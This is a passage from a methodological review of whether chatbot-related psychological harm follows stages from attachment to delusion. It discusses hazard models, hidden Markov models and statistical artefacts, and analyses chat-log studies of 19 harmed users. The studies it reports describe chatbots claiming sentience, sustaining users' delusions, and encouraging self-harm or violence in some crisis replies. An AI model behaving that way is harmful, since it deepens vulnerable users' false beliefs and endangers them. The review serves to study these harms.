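A user who becomes attached in week 30 has to count as unattached for the first 29 weeks. Suppose that 5,000 of the 20,000 unattached weeks came from users who became attached later, and that none of the four early cases occurred among those users. Counting them as attached from the day they signed up would change the rates to six in 10,000 attached weeks and four in 15,000 unattached weeks, and the ratio would drop from 6 to 2.25.

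A hazard ratio of 6 would show that false beliefs begin at a higher rate after attachment, but not that attachment has to come first. Cancer researchers distinguish these two possibilities when they study the order in which tumours acquire mutations. *Graphical Models Induced by Irreversible Event Accumulation on Trees* (2026) describes conjunctive Bayesian networks, in which certain events must come before others, and mutual hazard networks, in which an event only raises or lowers the rate of another. Chatbot researchers could fit both models to the same users to compare directly the claim that attachment must precede false beliefs with the weaker claim that it only raises their rate.

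Hazard models can also test whether each move has its own causes, as a stage theory requires. The rate of moving from state j to state k is

rate(j → k) = baseline(j → k) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where the x's are again things like loneliness and lost sleep, and every transition has its own set of b's. Researchers can fit the model once with separate weights for each transition and once with the same weights throughout, and see how much worse the second version does. If the two versions fit equally well, the data provide no reason to speak of stages in this sense. A real difference is hard to detect, though, because the late transitions are rare and each set of weights needs enough cases of its own.

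Loneliness could still lie behind both attachment and false beliefs, and adjusting for it works only if somebody measured it.

Multi-state models can handle moves in both directions. *Simultaneous evaluation of abstinence and relapse using a Markov chain model* applied one to smokers in a two-year randomised trial because people quit, relapse and quit again over many years. A comparison at one fixed date would miss most of these changes, and could just as easily miss that a chatbot user gave up a delusion in March and returned to it in May.

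### Order from a single snapshot

Alzheimer's disease develops over decades, and many patients have had only one or two full examinations, so dementia researchers try to work out the order of events from one visit per person. *Data-Driven Disease Progression Modelling* (Oxtoby, 2022) explains the main tool, the event-based model. An "event" is the point at which a measurement, such as the volume of a brain region, becomes abnormal. If many people have an abnormal protein level and normal memory, and hardly anyone has the reverse, the protein level probably changes first.

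For any proposed order, the calculation asks how well a person's measurements fit each possible position in the sequence:

likelihood for one person = average over k of [ P(first k measurements | abnormal) × P(remaining measurements | normal) ]

The same idea would be attractive for chatbots because a company could apply it to one week of messages from a million users. If the two events are attachment and false belief, and the marker for each is right 80% of the time, the probability that a user shows signs of belief but not attachment is 0.32 if belief comes first and 0.12 if attachment does. These figures are reversed for a user who shows signs of attachment but not belief. Users who show both signs or neither don't affect the comparison, so the inferred order depends entirely on which sign appears alone more often.

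This is a serious weakness for the present question. Suppose that 10% of users are attached, 1% have a false belief, and the two are independent. Among 10,000 users, about 990 will be attached without a false belief, and 90 will have a false belief without being attached. The method will almost certainly put attachment first, only because attachment is more common.

In dementia research, the method avoids this problem by relying on two assumptions. *Modelling the Neuroanatomical Progression of Alzheimer's Disease and Posterior Cortical Atrophy* (2020) explicitly assumes that measurements only get worse as the disease progresses and that events occur in the same order in every patient. These assumptions are reasonable when patients all have the same disease and lost brain cells don't grow back, but neither is safe for chatbot users, who can calm down, delete the app or lose their attachment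 to the chatbot.

The second assumption causes problems even with Alzheimer's disease. In *A data-driven model of biomarker changes in sporadic Alzheimer's disease*, Young, Oxtoby and colleagues (2014) analysed 14 events in 285 people, some healthy, some with mild impairment and some with dementia. Fourteen events can occur in about 87 billion orders. To test how stable the best order was, they repeated the analysis on 100 resampled versions of the data. The broad sequence changed little. Changes in the spinal fluid and faster brain shrinkage came first, then lower scores on memory and thinking tests along with shrinkage of two memory-related regions, and finally loss of volume elsewhere in the brain.

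In the whole sample, spinal fluid measures of the protein tau became abnormal before those of amyloid, which contradicts the usual view of the disease. Among people who already had abnormal amyloid or carried a high-risk gene, amyloid came first. A mixed group can thus produce an order that doesn't hold in the subgroup researchers care about most. A person's place in the sequence still helped predict whether they would develop dementia. Chatbot researchers could similarly test whether users placed later in a sequence come to harm sooner.

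Measurements that rise and then fall cause similar confusion. *Data-driven models of dominantly-inherited Alzheimer's disease progression* found that the order of amyloid and tau in the spinal fluid differed between genetic groups, and suggested that the amyloid measure may rise before it falls. Talk of a delusion might also rise and then fall.

*Extracting useful information about reversible evolutionary processes from irreversible evolutionary accumulation models* (2026) examines what happens when researchers wrongly assume that features, once acquired, are never lost. Suppose most people acquire feature 1, then feature 2, then feature 3, but one person has features 2 and 3 without 1. If features can be lost, that person has lost feature 1. A model that rules out loss can only explain the case by adding a second route that doesn't start with feature 1. Similarly, a man with a false belief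 and no attachment to his chatbot might never have been attached, or might have been attached earlier. Only the first possibility would refute the strong claim, and a single snapshot can't show which is true. The paper does find that models that wrongly rule out loss can still recover the main order of acquisition.

Newer versions relax the assumption that everyone follows the same order. *Bayesian Event-Based Model for Disease Subtype and Stage Inference* (2025) sorts patients into subtypes that each have their own sequence, which is roughly what the separate-routes account proposes for chatbot harm. It also warns that nobody has rigorously tested the most popular earlier method of this kind on data that break its assumptions, including data in which the disease has no discrete stages. *TEMPO* (2026) aims to estimate the time between events as well as their order, but its model is trained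 on simulated patients. Research on chatbots mostly doesn't need these methods, because the logs already contain the dates that dementia researchers have to reconstruct.

### Choosing between the tables

A transition table that allows movement in any direction will always fit the data at least as well as a forward-only table, because the forward-only table is the special case where the probability of every backward move is zero. The less restricted table is therefore preferable only if it fits enough better to justify the extra probabilities.

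Information criteria answer with a fixed penalty. If L is the highest likelihood a model can reach, g the number of probabilities it has to estimate and n the number of people, then

AIC = −2 log L + 2g

BIC = −2 log L + g log n

and the model with the lower score wins. With three states, free movement has six transition probabilities to estimate and a forward-only table has three. For 500 users, AIC prefers free movement if it raises log L by more than 3, whereas BIC demands more than 9.3. The two can easily disagree, and a researcher who is fond of stages could pick the criterion afterwards. Bartolucci and colleagues usually favour BIC for choosing the number of states, since AIC tends to find too many.

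Held-out prediction is easier to trust. Researchers fit each model to some of the data and then check how much probability it gives to the rest. Lan and colleagues did this with Netflix viewing records to look for moods such as wanting to rewatch something familiar. They fitted models with two to seven states and tested them on later days. Going from four states to five improved the score by 0.0072 per day, and a sixth state added only 0.0018, so they stopped at five. A seventh added slightly more than the sixth, which suggests that choosing five was partly a judgement.

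To test order in chat logs, researchers should hold out whole users rather than scattered messages, because a model fitted to half of someone's week has an unfair advantage in predicting the other half. Held-out prediction also works for models without states, such as the model of continuous influence that Mehta and colleagues fitted to chat logs. Researchers need to compare hidden-state models with models of this kind, because even the best hidden-state model may describe states that don't exist.

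The usual likelihood ratio test needs a lower threshold for a forward-only model. The test doubles the gap in log L and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. This comparison assumes that an estimate can fall on either side of the true value, but if the true chance of returning is zero, the estimate can't fall below it. In the simplest case, about half of all samples will show no gap, and the correct 5% threshold is about 2.7 rather than 3.8. The usual threshold favours stages because it keeps forward-only models that should be rejected.

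With several zeros in the table, the correct threshold is harder to work out, and the practical solution is a bootstrap. Researchers fit the forward-only model, use it to simulate perhaps 1,000 datasets in which nobody goes back, and fit both models to each one. If the real gap in fit is larger than at least 95% of the simulated gaps, they reject the forward-only model. The test depends on the simulation being realistic. If real coders repeat their mistakes and simulated coders don't, a run of wrong labels will look like a return to an earlier state.

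### Emotional states in consultations

Researchers have begun to apply hidden Markov models to conversations, but have not yet used them to settle whether conversational states follow a set order. In *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking*, Ragu and Jonelagadda (2026) analysed 57 mock medical consultations. Software scored each utterance for how positive and how energetic it was, and the models grouped the scores into emotional states.

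They compared an ordinary hidden Markov model with a "sticky" one, which has a built-in preference for staying in the same state:

| | Ordinary | Sticky |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a state, in utterances | 3.0 | 9.7 |
| Changes of state per consultation | 21.1 | 5.3 |
| Average log-likelihood | 45.6 | 44.2 |
| Agreement with labels from GPT-5.4 (1 is perfect) | 0.23 | 0.43 |

Ragu and Jonelagadda prefer the sticky model, although it fits the scores slightly less well, mainly because its states last longer and it agrees better with the labels from GPT-5.4. The longer states are expected, because they built the model to favour them. They also told GPT-5.4 to mark only changes big enough to alter a clinician's approach, so its labels were bound to favour long phases. The sticky model may well be more useful to a doctor, but these results can't show that emotions in a consultation come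 in phases. The researchers want human raters to replace GPT-5.4.

The study did not test whether the states occur in order. Both models let any state follow any other, and neither was compared with a model that allows only forward moves. In one consultation from the study, the patient and doctor start and end in the most positive state. The study also concerns people talking to a doctor rather than a chatbot, and it did not cover false beliefs or include any follow-up after the appointment.

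*Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the subject, since it tracks the emotions of simulated users during conversations with chatbots. It divides a continuous scale from very negative to very positive into intervals and estimates the chance of moving up or down between them after each exchange. The resulting transition table can show whether a chatbot tends to improve its simulated users' mood. But because the states are defined as intervals on a scale, the table can't show whether emotions fall into distinct states or only vary continuously.

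## How an analysis can find stages that do not exist

Software for hidden-state models returns states and a transition table even when the people in the data never went through stages. Invented data show how this happens, because whoever invents them knows whether they contain stages. Some of the errors that produce false stages can also hide real ones, and so can several of the remedies.

### Common signs come first

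Suppose that four markers have nothing to do with each other. Users call the chatbot a friend, declare love for it, call it sentient and announce a secret mission, at average rates of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 times a year. The chance that the four first appear in exactly that order is

4/7.5 × 2/3.5 × 1/1.5 ≈ 0.20

Each fraction is the rate of the next marker divided by the combined rate of all markers that haven't appeared yet. So if researchers follow people until all four have appeared, about 20% will show them in the "right" order. A researcher who assumed that all 24 possible orders were equally likely would expect 4.2%. Among 200 people, about 41 would follow the order when the researcher expected eight, which would look like overwhelming evidence for stages. Comparing markers in pairs is even more misleading, since 89% of people would call the chatbot a friend before they announced a mission.

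Researchers should compare the number of real users who follow the order with the number expected if the markers were unrelated. To find the expected number, they estimate how often each marker first appears among users who haven't yet shown it, simulate users whose markers appear independently at those rates, and count how many follow the order. The simulated logs should end when the real ones do, because rare markers are often missing from short logs.

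Even a share well above the simulated one would not establish stages, because real markers can have a common cause. This problem arose in research on the "gateway" theory, which holds that using marijuana makes people more likely to use harder drugs. RAND's *Using Marijuana May Not Raise the Risk of Using Harder Drugs* (2003) describes a model with no gateway effect, in which only three things determined when a young person started a drug: when they first had the opportunity, their general propensity to use drugs, and chance. In surveys of more than 58,000 Americans aged 12 to 25, 1.6% of adolescents had tried hard drugs before marijuana. The model predicted 1.1%, so it produced a stricter order than the surveys found, without any gateway effect.

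RAND points out that this doesn't disprove the gateway theory. But *Evaluating the drug use "gateway" theory using cross-national data* (2010) also concluded that the pattern at least partly reflects unmeasured common causes. In *Predictors of Marijuana Use in Adolescents Before and After Licit Drug Use*, 28 of the marijuana users (22.4%) had not followed the usual order from legal drugs to marijuana. The alternative order predicted substance use disorder as accurately as the usual one.

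Opportunity probably matters with chatbots too. A user can grow fond of a chatbot on the first evening, but developing a grand theory of physics takes longer. Researchers should therefore run a second simulation in which users differ in general vulnerability and some markers take longer to appear, but no marker causes another.

### Smooth change divided into groups

Growth mixture models sort people into groups by the shape of their trajectories. They usually assume a bell curve within each group, so if the real distribution is lopsided, the software can match it by adding groups.

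A questionnaire might measure how much users' attachment rises over a year in two hypothetical populations. In the first, attachment rises by an average of about 3 points for 90% of users and about 6 points for the other 10%, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The second is a single group whose increases follow a gamma distribution, with a long tail of users whose attachment rises more than most.

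| | Two real groups | One skewed group |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Standard deviation | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Skewness (0 for a bell curve) | 0.80 | 0.82 |

With 1,000 people, BIC would favour two bell curves over one by a wide margin in either population. A company might then announce that a tenth of its users are "rapid escalators" when no such group exists.

*Nonnormality and a Small Latent Class in Growth Mixture Modeling* finds that false groups of this kind tend to be very small. The group harmed by chatbots is probably also very small, so it could be hard to tell from a false one. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) observe that researchers often want to read the groups as literal subpopulations, even though a set of groups can also approximate one continuous distribution. A sensible check is to fit a single group whose distribution can be skewed, then see whether adding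 groups still improves the fit.

Steady change can produce false stages. Suppose everyone's score rises by one point a month, from 1 in January to 12 in December. A model with three states could divide the year into four-month blocks, with average scores of 2.5, 6.5 and 10.5. Everyone would pass through the states in order, and nobody would go back.

The error would be visible in the scores within each state, which still rise by three points between the first month and the last. The move to the next state adds only one point, the same as any other month. If the stages were real, scores should level off within a stage and change more sharply between stages. Researchers can check for this pattern by plotting each person's scores around the date of the supposed transition.

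### Too many states

The usual criteria for choosing the number of states can also lead an analyst to include states that do not exist. In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) simulated animals with two states, roughly "foraging or resting" and "travelling". They then added complications that the standard model ignores, one at a time. For each complication, they created 100 datasets of 5,000 observations each and fitted models with two to five states. The table shows how often each criterion correctly selected two states.

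| Complication | Two states chosen by AIC | Two states chosen by BIC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100% |
| Large errors in 0.5% of observations | 0% | 30% |
| Lasting differences between animals | 3% | 79% |
| A daily rhythm | 0% | 14% |
| Observations that resemble the previous one, even within a state | 0% | 5% |

Chat logs probably have all four complications. Users paste in long documents, some people are always effusive, many write differently late at night, and a running joke makes one week resemble the next. More data will not solve the problem, because the improvement in fit from an extra stage that compensates for a flaw in the model grows in proportion to the number of observations, while BIC's penalty for that stage grows only with the logarithm of that number.

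The researchers also followed one muskox in Greenland for nearly three years. Biologists expected three or four kinds of behaviour, but the model-selection criteria AIC and BIC kept improving as the researchers added states, up to nine, the most they tried. In the five-state model, two states involved hardly any movement and may have differed only in GPS error. An analysis of chatbot users could similarly find a nonexistent stage between ordinary use and false belief.

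A third criterion, ICL, favours states that are clearly distinct, and it did much better in most of these simulations. But it can merge real states that look alike. Early attachment and simple friendliness may produce very similar messages, so ICL could hide a real stage.

Pohle and colleagues doubt that any formal criterion can settle the number of states. They recommend choosing a plausible range in advance, inspecting what each extra state captures, checking where the model fits badly, and using formal criteria only as guidance. If several models remain reasonable, researchers should report them all. They admit that the choice will be somewhat subjective. The most important check for a test of order is whether the same order appears with three, four and five states.

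### People who differ but never change

Suppose half of all users declare love for the chatbot in 80% of weeks and the other half in 20% of weeks. Each person's rate stays constant, and their weeks are independent of each other. In the combined data, someone who declares love this week has a 68% chance of doing so next week, compared with 32% for someone who doesn't. Attachment therefore looks like a state that is hard to leave.

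The remedy is the version of latent transition analysis with a baseline for each person. Wen and Zhu (2021) explain that Muthén and Asparouhov proposed it in 2020 as random-intercept latent transition analysis (RI-LTA). In simplified form,

log-odds of a marker = a(state) + λ × f(person)

where a depends on the person's present state, f is the personal baseline, and λ is how strongly the baseline affects that marker. An effusive user has a high f and can declare love often without being in the attached state.

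Personal baselines can greatly change the results. Wen and Zhu analyzed two rounds of data about students' motivation with and without them. Students strongly motivated by both interest in the subject and outside rewards had a 68.9% chance of staying in that group in the standard analysis, but a 33.0% chance in the analysis with personal baselines.

Personal baselines can also remove a real effect. If a user became attached before the first survey and stayed attached throughout, the model may treat the attachment as part of the user's personality. *When Is RI-LTA Necessary?*, a simulation study with more than 648,000 datasets, found that personal baselines gave more accurate results when there were lasting differences between people, particularly when people moved between groups often. But the baselines could also filter out long-term patterns that researchers wanted to study, so the paper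 recommends fitting the model both with and without them. For chatbot users, records from before the first conversation would help more than either model, because they could show whether an effusive user had always written that way.

### Results for groups that fail for individuals

As the grief studies showed, averages can peak in order without any one person following that order. A correlation across people can mislead in a similar way. In an invented example from *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025), everyone becomes less anxious after a drink, but people who drink more are more anxious overall. A survey on a single evening would suggest that drinking raises anxiety, even though it lowers anxiety for every person surveyed.

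In 2004, the psychologist Peter Molenaar argued that results for a population carry over to every individual if the process is "ergodic", meaning that its statistical properties stay the same over time and are the same for everyone. Hamaker and Schuurman note that developmental processes can't meet the first condition. A stage theory describes a developmental process, so if the theory is true, a survey at one point in time is a poor guide to what happens within a person.

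Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, measured the gap in six datasets. In one, 78 people, 43 of them with anxiety or depression, reported their feelings four times a day for 30 days. The correlation between fear and avoiding activities averaged 0.46 across people but only 0.23 within a person. The within-person correlation also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.23. If everyone had the same underlying correlation, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.08 with this many reports. *Person, Population, Mechanism* points out that a few people had a negative correlation, so they seemed more likely to approach a situation when afraid.

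A researcher could find stages that do not exist by ranking different chatbot users from mildly attached to severely deluded and treating the ranking as a sequence that each user goes through. Averaging across users can also hide real sequences. If half of users become attached before they form a false belief and the other half form the belief first, average attachment and average belief will rise together.

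Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, replied that group results can still be informative about individuals if researchers account for the relevant differences between people and over time. Randomised experiments can also help, although they give an effect for the average person. This correction is fair, so researchers don't need a separate theory for every user, but they must observe each person often enough to find out which differences matter.

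### Coding errors that look like movement

Suppose a coder gives each week one of two labels and is right 80% of the time. If a user never changes, two neighbouring labels differ whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Ten weeks contain nine neighbouring pairs, so the user will appear to change about 2.9 times on average.

| Accuracy of each label | False moves in ten weeks |
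|---|---|
| 80% | 2.9 |
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 95% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.2 |

At 80% accuracy, about 89% of users who never change will appear to move at least once. Roughly half of these apparent moves will be backwards, so random errors tend to hide a real order by adding reversals and skipped states.

Coding errors can create a false order when coders wrongly report one state more often than another. Suppose a coder wrongly reports attachment in 5% of weeks and a false belief in 1%. Among users who have neither, the first mistaken report of attachment will come before the first mistaken report of a false belief about 83% of the time, so an analysis that dates each state by its first label will show attachment usually preceding belief.

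A hidden-state model can allow for coding errors, especially if researchers have measured the coder's accuracy separately for each marker. A simpler remedy is to count a state only when it appears two weeks in a row. At 80% accuracy, this cuts the chance of a false start from 20% in any one week to 4% for any pair of weeks, provided the errors are independent. But it excludes any real state that lasts only a week, which is a serious problem if some users move from ordinary use to delusion within days.

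### Coders who know what comes next

The message "You're the only one who understands what I've discovered" could be a sign of attachment, a sign of a false belief, or a joke. A coder who has read about stages may choose attachment if they see that the message comes from a user's first week, but false belief if they see that it comes from week 40.

Suppose 30% of a user's messages are ambiguous in this way in every month of the year. A coder who doesn't know the dates might label half of them as false beliefs, or 15% of all messages each month. A coder who expects stages might label none of them that way in the first six months and all of them in the last six. The share of messages labelled as false beliefs would then rise from 0% to 30%, although the user hadn't changed. Because these errors all favour the expected stages, adding more users to the study would only make the false result look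 more certain. A language model that codes whole conversations in order could have the same bias.

Removing the dates and shuffling the messages would hide their order from coders, but coders often need earlier messages to recognise a joke or a role play. A reasonable compromise is to show each message with a fixed number of preceding ones, without dates, and to present these excerpts in random order. Researchers can also have separate coders label some of the logs in their original order. If the expected sequence is much clearer in the second set of labels, either the coders' expectations or the extra context could be responsible, and researchers will have to read the messages that the two groups labelled differently to find out which.

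### Running the analysis on invented users

Researchers can test for most of these problems together by running their whole analysis on simulated users before they look at the real results. They need two kinds of simulated data, one with stages and one without, because an analysis can miss real stages as well as find false ones.

| Problem | Can create false stages | Can hide real stages |
|---|---|---|
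| Common markers appear first | Yes | Rarely, unless a real later stage has a very common marker |
| Smooth or skewed change | Yes | No |
| Wrong number of states | Yes, with too many | Yes, with too few |
| Lasting differences between people | Yes | Yes, if the remedy removes long-lasting states |
| Group results applied to individuals | Yes | Yes, if people follow different sequences |
| Random coding errors | Yes, if false alarms are more common for one marker | Yes, by adding reversals and skips |
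| Coders who expect an order | Yes | Yes, if the real order is different |

Suppose the analysis finds ordered stages in 80 of 100 datasets that contain them and in 30 of 100 that don't. It would then be only about 2.7 times as likely to find stages in the real data if they exist as if they don't, however small the reported p-value. If researchers could reduce the false findings from 30 to two without losing any of the 80 correct ones, that ratio would rise to 40.

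## What chat logs show about order

Chat logs avoid the worst problem with interviews, because users wrote the messages before they knew how things would turn out. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many of the users came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences, and others had appeared in the press. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

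Two users account for nearly half of the messages in the logs, while five supplied only one conversation each. Eleven logs have dates, and these cover between 346 and 1,006 days, which is long enough to show slow change.

The researchers left out logs without evidence of delusions, so the study can't show how often people become attached to a chatbot without developing delusions. They also interviewed many of the same people for the study by Yang and colleagues, so the interviews and the logs are not independent evidence.

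### What the 19 users had in common

Moore and colleagues defined 28 codes, each marking one kind of message, such as a user declaring romantic interest or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. In the average log, 15.5% of the user's messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. All 19 users expressed friendship towards the chatbot and treated it as a person, and 15 expressed romantic interest.

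The figure of 15 appears to count only users with at least five romantic messages, since a preprint of the paper also reports that all 19 logs contained some. By that cut-off, four users developed delusions without romantic attachment. If one romantic message is enough, or if friendship counts as attachment, all 19 users had both attachment and delusions, but neither count shows whether the attachment or the delusions came first.

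Moore and colleagues make one claim about order. From reading the logs, they describe beliefs about the chatbot's sentience and abilities as "upstream" of other delusions, such as fantastical scientific discoveries made with its help. They may be right, but they formed this impression knowing how each log ended and did not test it against dates.

Moore and colleagues' summaries of the logs also suggest more than one route. One user discussed physics with the chatbot, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. The summary mentions no bond with the chatbot. Another user was writing a screenplay and fell in love with one of its characters after the chatbot wrote love letters as that character. Moore and colleagues noticed two groups of users. One formed friendships with the chatbot and explored science-fiction delusions, and the other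 formed romances. This pattern fits the separate-routes account at least as well as a single sequence.

The timing of the longest conversations doesn't suggest a slow build-up either. In four of the 11 dated logs, the longest conversation came within roughly the first 5% of the user's conversations, though a long conversation doesn't necessarily involve delusion.

### How accurate the labels are

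Moore and colleagues used an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, to code 391,562 messages, which were too many to code by hand. For each code, the model was given a message along with the three before it and scored the message from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 counted as a match, though some codes required at least 9.

The researchers checked 560 messages, 20 for each code, half of which the model had flagged. The model's labels matched the majority's among three human raters 77.9% of the time. Agreement beyond chance was 0.57 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.61 among the raters. Most of the model's errors were false alarms. It flagged 116 of the 369 messages that the raters thought did not match a code, and missed eight of the 191 that they thought did.

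Accuracy varied a lot between codes:

| Code | Flags the raters accepted | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 11 of 12 | 0.90 |
| Chatbot claims to be sentient | 13 of 14 | 0.89 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |
| User endorses a delusion | 8 of 12 | 0.40 |
| User expresses friendship | 5 of 12 | 0.36 |
| Chatbot encourages or helps with violence | 3 of 10 | 0.30 |

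Twenty messages per code are too few for precise figures, but the two most accurate codes in the table concern the chatbot, while a stage model is about the user. Human raters also found the users hard to judge, with inter-rater agreement of 0.40 on users' romantic interest and 0.53 on users' delusions.

Errors like these distort a date of onset much more than an estimate of how common something is, because researchers can correct the latter for them. If a coder wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages as romantic, a user is more likely than not to have a false flag after 69 messages. The heaviest user in the study exchanged about 208 messages a day with the chatbot. If half of those were the user's own, the first false flag would probably come on the first day. Dating attachment from the first flagged message would therefore put it near the start of almost any long log.

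Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to pick out messages for people to read. They had people read the messages flagged for the most sensitive codes, and kept 69 of 81 about suicide or self-harm and 82 of 133 about violence towards others.

Automated coders for companion apps have had similar results. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several open-source models on 14 signs that a user depends too heavily on a chatbot for emotional support. For 12 of the signs, at least one configuration did well enough. A researcher with new logs would have to choose a configuration in advance. Nguyen and colleagues are also unsure how well the results generalise for behaviours that few of their users showed.

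Accuracy could also change during a spiral. One of the 19 users eventually talked with the chatbot in obscure metaphors, which a coder might read as poetry. A check on a random sample of messages could miss this change, so researchers should check early and late messages separately.

### Links within three messages

Moore and colleagues then examined which codes tend to follow which. For each message with a given code, they checked whether a second code appeared in any of the next three messages. They compared how often this happened with the rate expected from the second code's overall frequency.

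After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. After a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely to claim sentience. (These are ratios of odds, which exaggerate the change when something is already common. An odds ratio of 3.9 would raise a 50% chance to 80%.)

Just after expressing romantic interest, users were less likely than usual to express a delusion, at 0.4 times the usual odds. This is the finding closest to the proposed move from attachment to false belief, and it is in the opposite direction. It does little to refute the stage model, however, because someone who is flirting with a chatbot probably isn't discussing a delusion in the same minute.

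A window of three messages is too short to detect a progression that takes months. If the heaviest user had taken three months to go from attachment to a fixed belief, about 19,000 messages would have separated the two. Links between nearby messages can't establish a long sequence either, because a link can repeat hundreds of times without the user's condition changing.

A link can also appear when neither message affects the other. Suppose one conversation in ten is a romantic role play in which a random half of the messages are romantic, and the other nine contain no romance. Overall, 5% of messages are romantic, so the method's expected rate of romance in three-message windows is 14%. After a romantic message, the actual rate is 87.5%, because the conversation must be one of the role plays. The resulting odds ratio is 42.

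Comparing the three messages after a romantic one with the three before it would help test for order, since a role play would raise the rate of sentience claims in both. Moore and colleagues report that affectionate messages tend to appear close to claims of sentience, either before or after them. This would be expected if romantic messages and sentience claims occur in the same conversations. The coding may add to the effect, because Gemini coded each message with the three preceding ones as context, so a romantic message could have affected how it coded the next one.

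The short window is more useful to a safety team because it shows how chatbots respond in a crisis. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. The 33.3% figure is uncertain because raters accepted only three of the ten flags they checked for that code.

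Crises involving suicide, self-harm or violence are too rare in the logs to test the last step of a stage model. Only three users sent five or more messages about suicide or self-harm, and two sent that many about violence.

### Romance and longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also found that after a romantic message, from either side, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. This sounds like evidence that romance comes first and heavy use follows. They estimated it with a regression for each code:

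log(messages remaining) = a + b × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + c × (share of the conversation completed)

The last term means that the regression compares messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through a conversation. At that point, the number of messages still to come equals the number already sent. A romantic message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has about 500 messages on either side of it, while an ordinary message halfway through a 100-message conversation has about 50. Romance would therefore predict the number of earlier messages about as well as it predicts the number of later ones.

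The regression shows that romantic messages occur in longer conversations. It can't show whether romance keeps people talking or long conversations turn romantic, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. A better test would take conversations that had reached the same length, say 50 messages, and check whether those that had already turned romantic went on longer. That test would still only look within single conversations, and the median conversation in these logs has 14 messages.

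### Four paths of influence

Mehta and colleagues used almost the same messages from the same 19 people to study how delusions persist within a conversation. They coded each message only for whether it endorsed a delusion. Their model estimates four paths of influence: from chatbot to user, from user to chatbot, and from each one's earlier messages to their own later ones.

For the user's next message, the model is

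log-odds of a delusion = personal baseline + b₁ × (influence from chatbot) + b₂ × (influence from own earlier messages)

and there is a matching equation for the chatbot. Each influence works like a leaking tank. A delusional message adds one unit, and at every turn a fixed share drains away:

new level = e^(−λ) × (old level + new delusional messages)

Each b is the strength of a path, and λ is the path's rate of decay, so its half-life is 0.69/λ turns. The two "odds" columns below are calculated from the estimates and show how much one delusional message multiplies the odds of another at the next turn and at the third.

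| Path | Strength (b) | Half-life, in turns | Odds, next turn | Odds, third turn | Average influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.10 | 0.38 |
| User to own messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.5 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 1.7 | 1.09 |

The user strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but by the third turn this effect has almost gone, and the chatbot's effect on the user is slightly larger. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages is the largest on average, because it fades slowly and because chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, compared with 15.3% for users. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it.

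An experiment with the same logs supports part of this picture. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed excerpts to newer models with varying amounts of the earlier conversation attached. Another 100 messages of history raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after allowing for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. The users' messages were fixed, so the experiment can't show how users would have reacted to the new replies. On the same excerpts, 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies were delusional, compared with 50.3% of GPT-4o's, so the strengths in the table may not hold for current chatbots.

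To test whether chatbots influence users at all, Mehta and colleagues removed the path from chatbot to user and fitted the model again. The fit got worse, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 on 3 degrees of freedom, where about 8 is enough for statistical significance. But with so many messages, even a small improvement in fit can produce a very large statistic. Across about 181,000 user messages, including the path raises the probability that the model gives to each correct label by about 0.8% on average.

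The result also doesn't exclude hidden states. Suppose half of all conversations are in an ordinary state, in which each side endorses a delusion in 5% of its messages, and half are in a delusional state, in which each side does so in 60%. Neither side influences the other. A user would still endorse a delusion 56% of the time after a delusional reply and 21% of the time after any other reply, because most delusional replies occur in conversations that are in the delusional state. A feedback model fitted to these data would wrongly find influence from chatbot to user. Mehta and colleagues accept that unmeasured causes could produce such a pattern, and they don't present their result as proof of causation.

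A model without stages can describe much of how delusions persist in these conversations, which is some evidence for the feedback account. But the researchers compared only two feedback models, so it is unknown how a staged model would perform against them. They plan to release the labels, without text or dates, so others could test a staged model.

An even more serious limitation for detecting slow stages is that the model resets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation and gives each user one baseline for the whole log. Suppose a user rarely expressed delusions until March and did so constantly afterwards. The model can't represent that change. Its estimated baseline would fall somewhere in between, and it would attribute much of the rest to influence within conversations. A months-long stage in the logs could therefore appear only as strong self-influence.

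The labels also add some uncertainty. Human raters judged that about a third of the user messages labelled as delusional were not delusional, but the model treats every label as correct.

### A million and a half separate conversations

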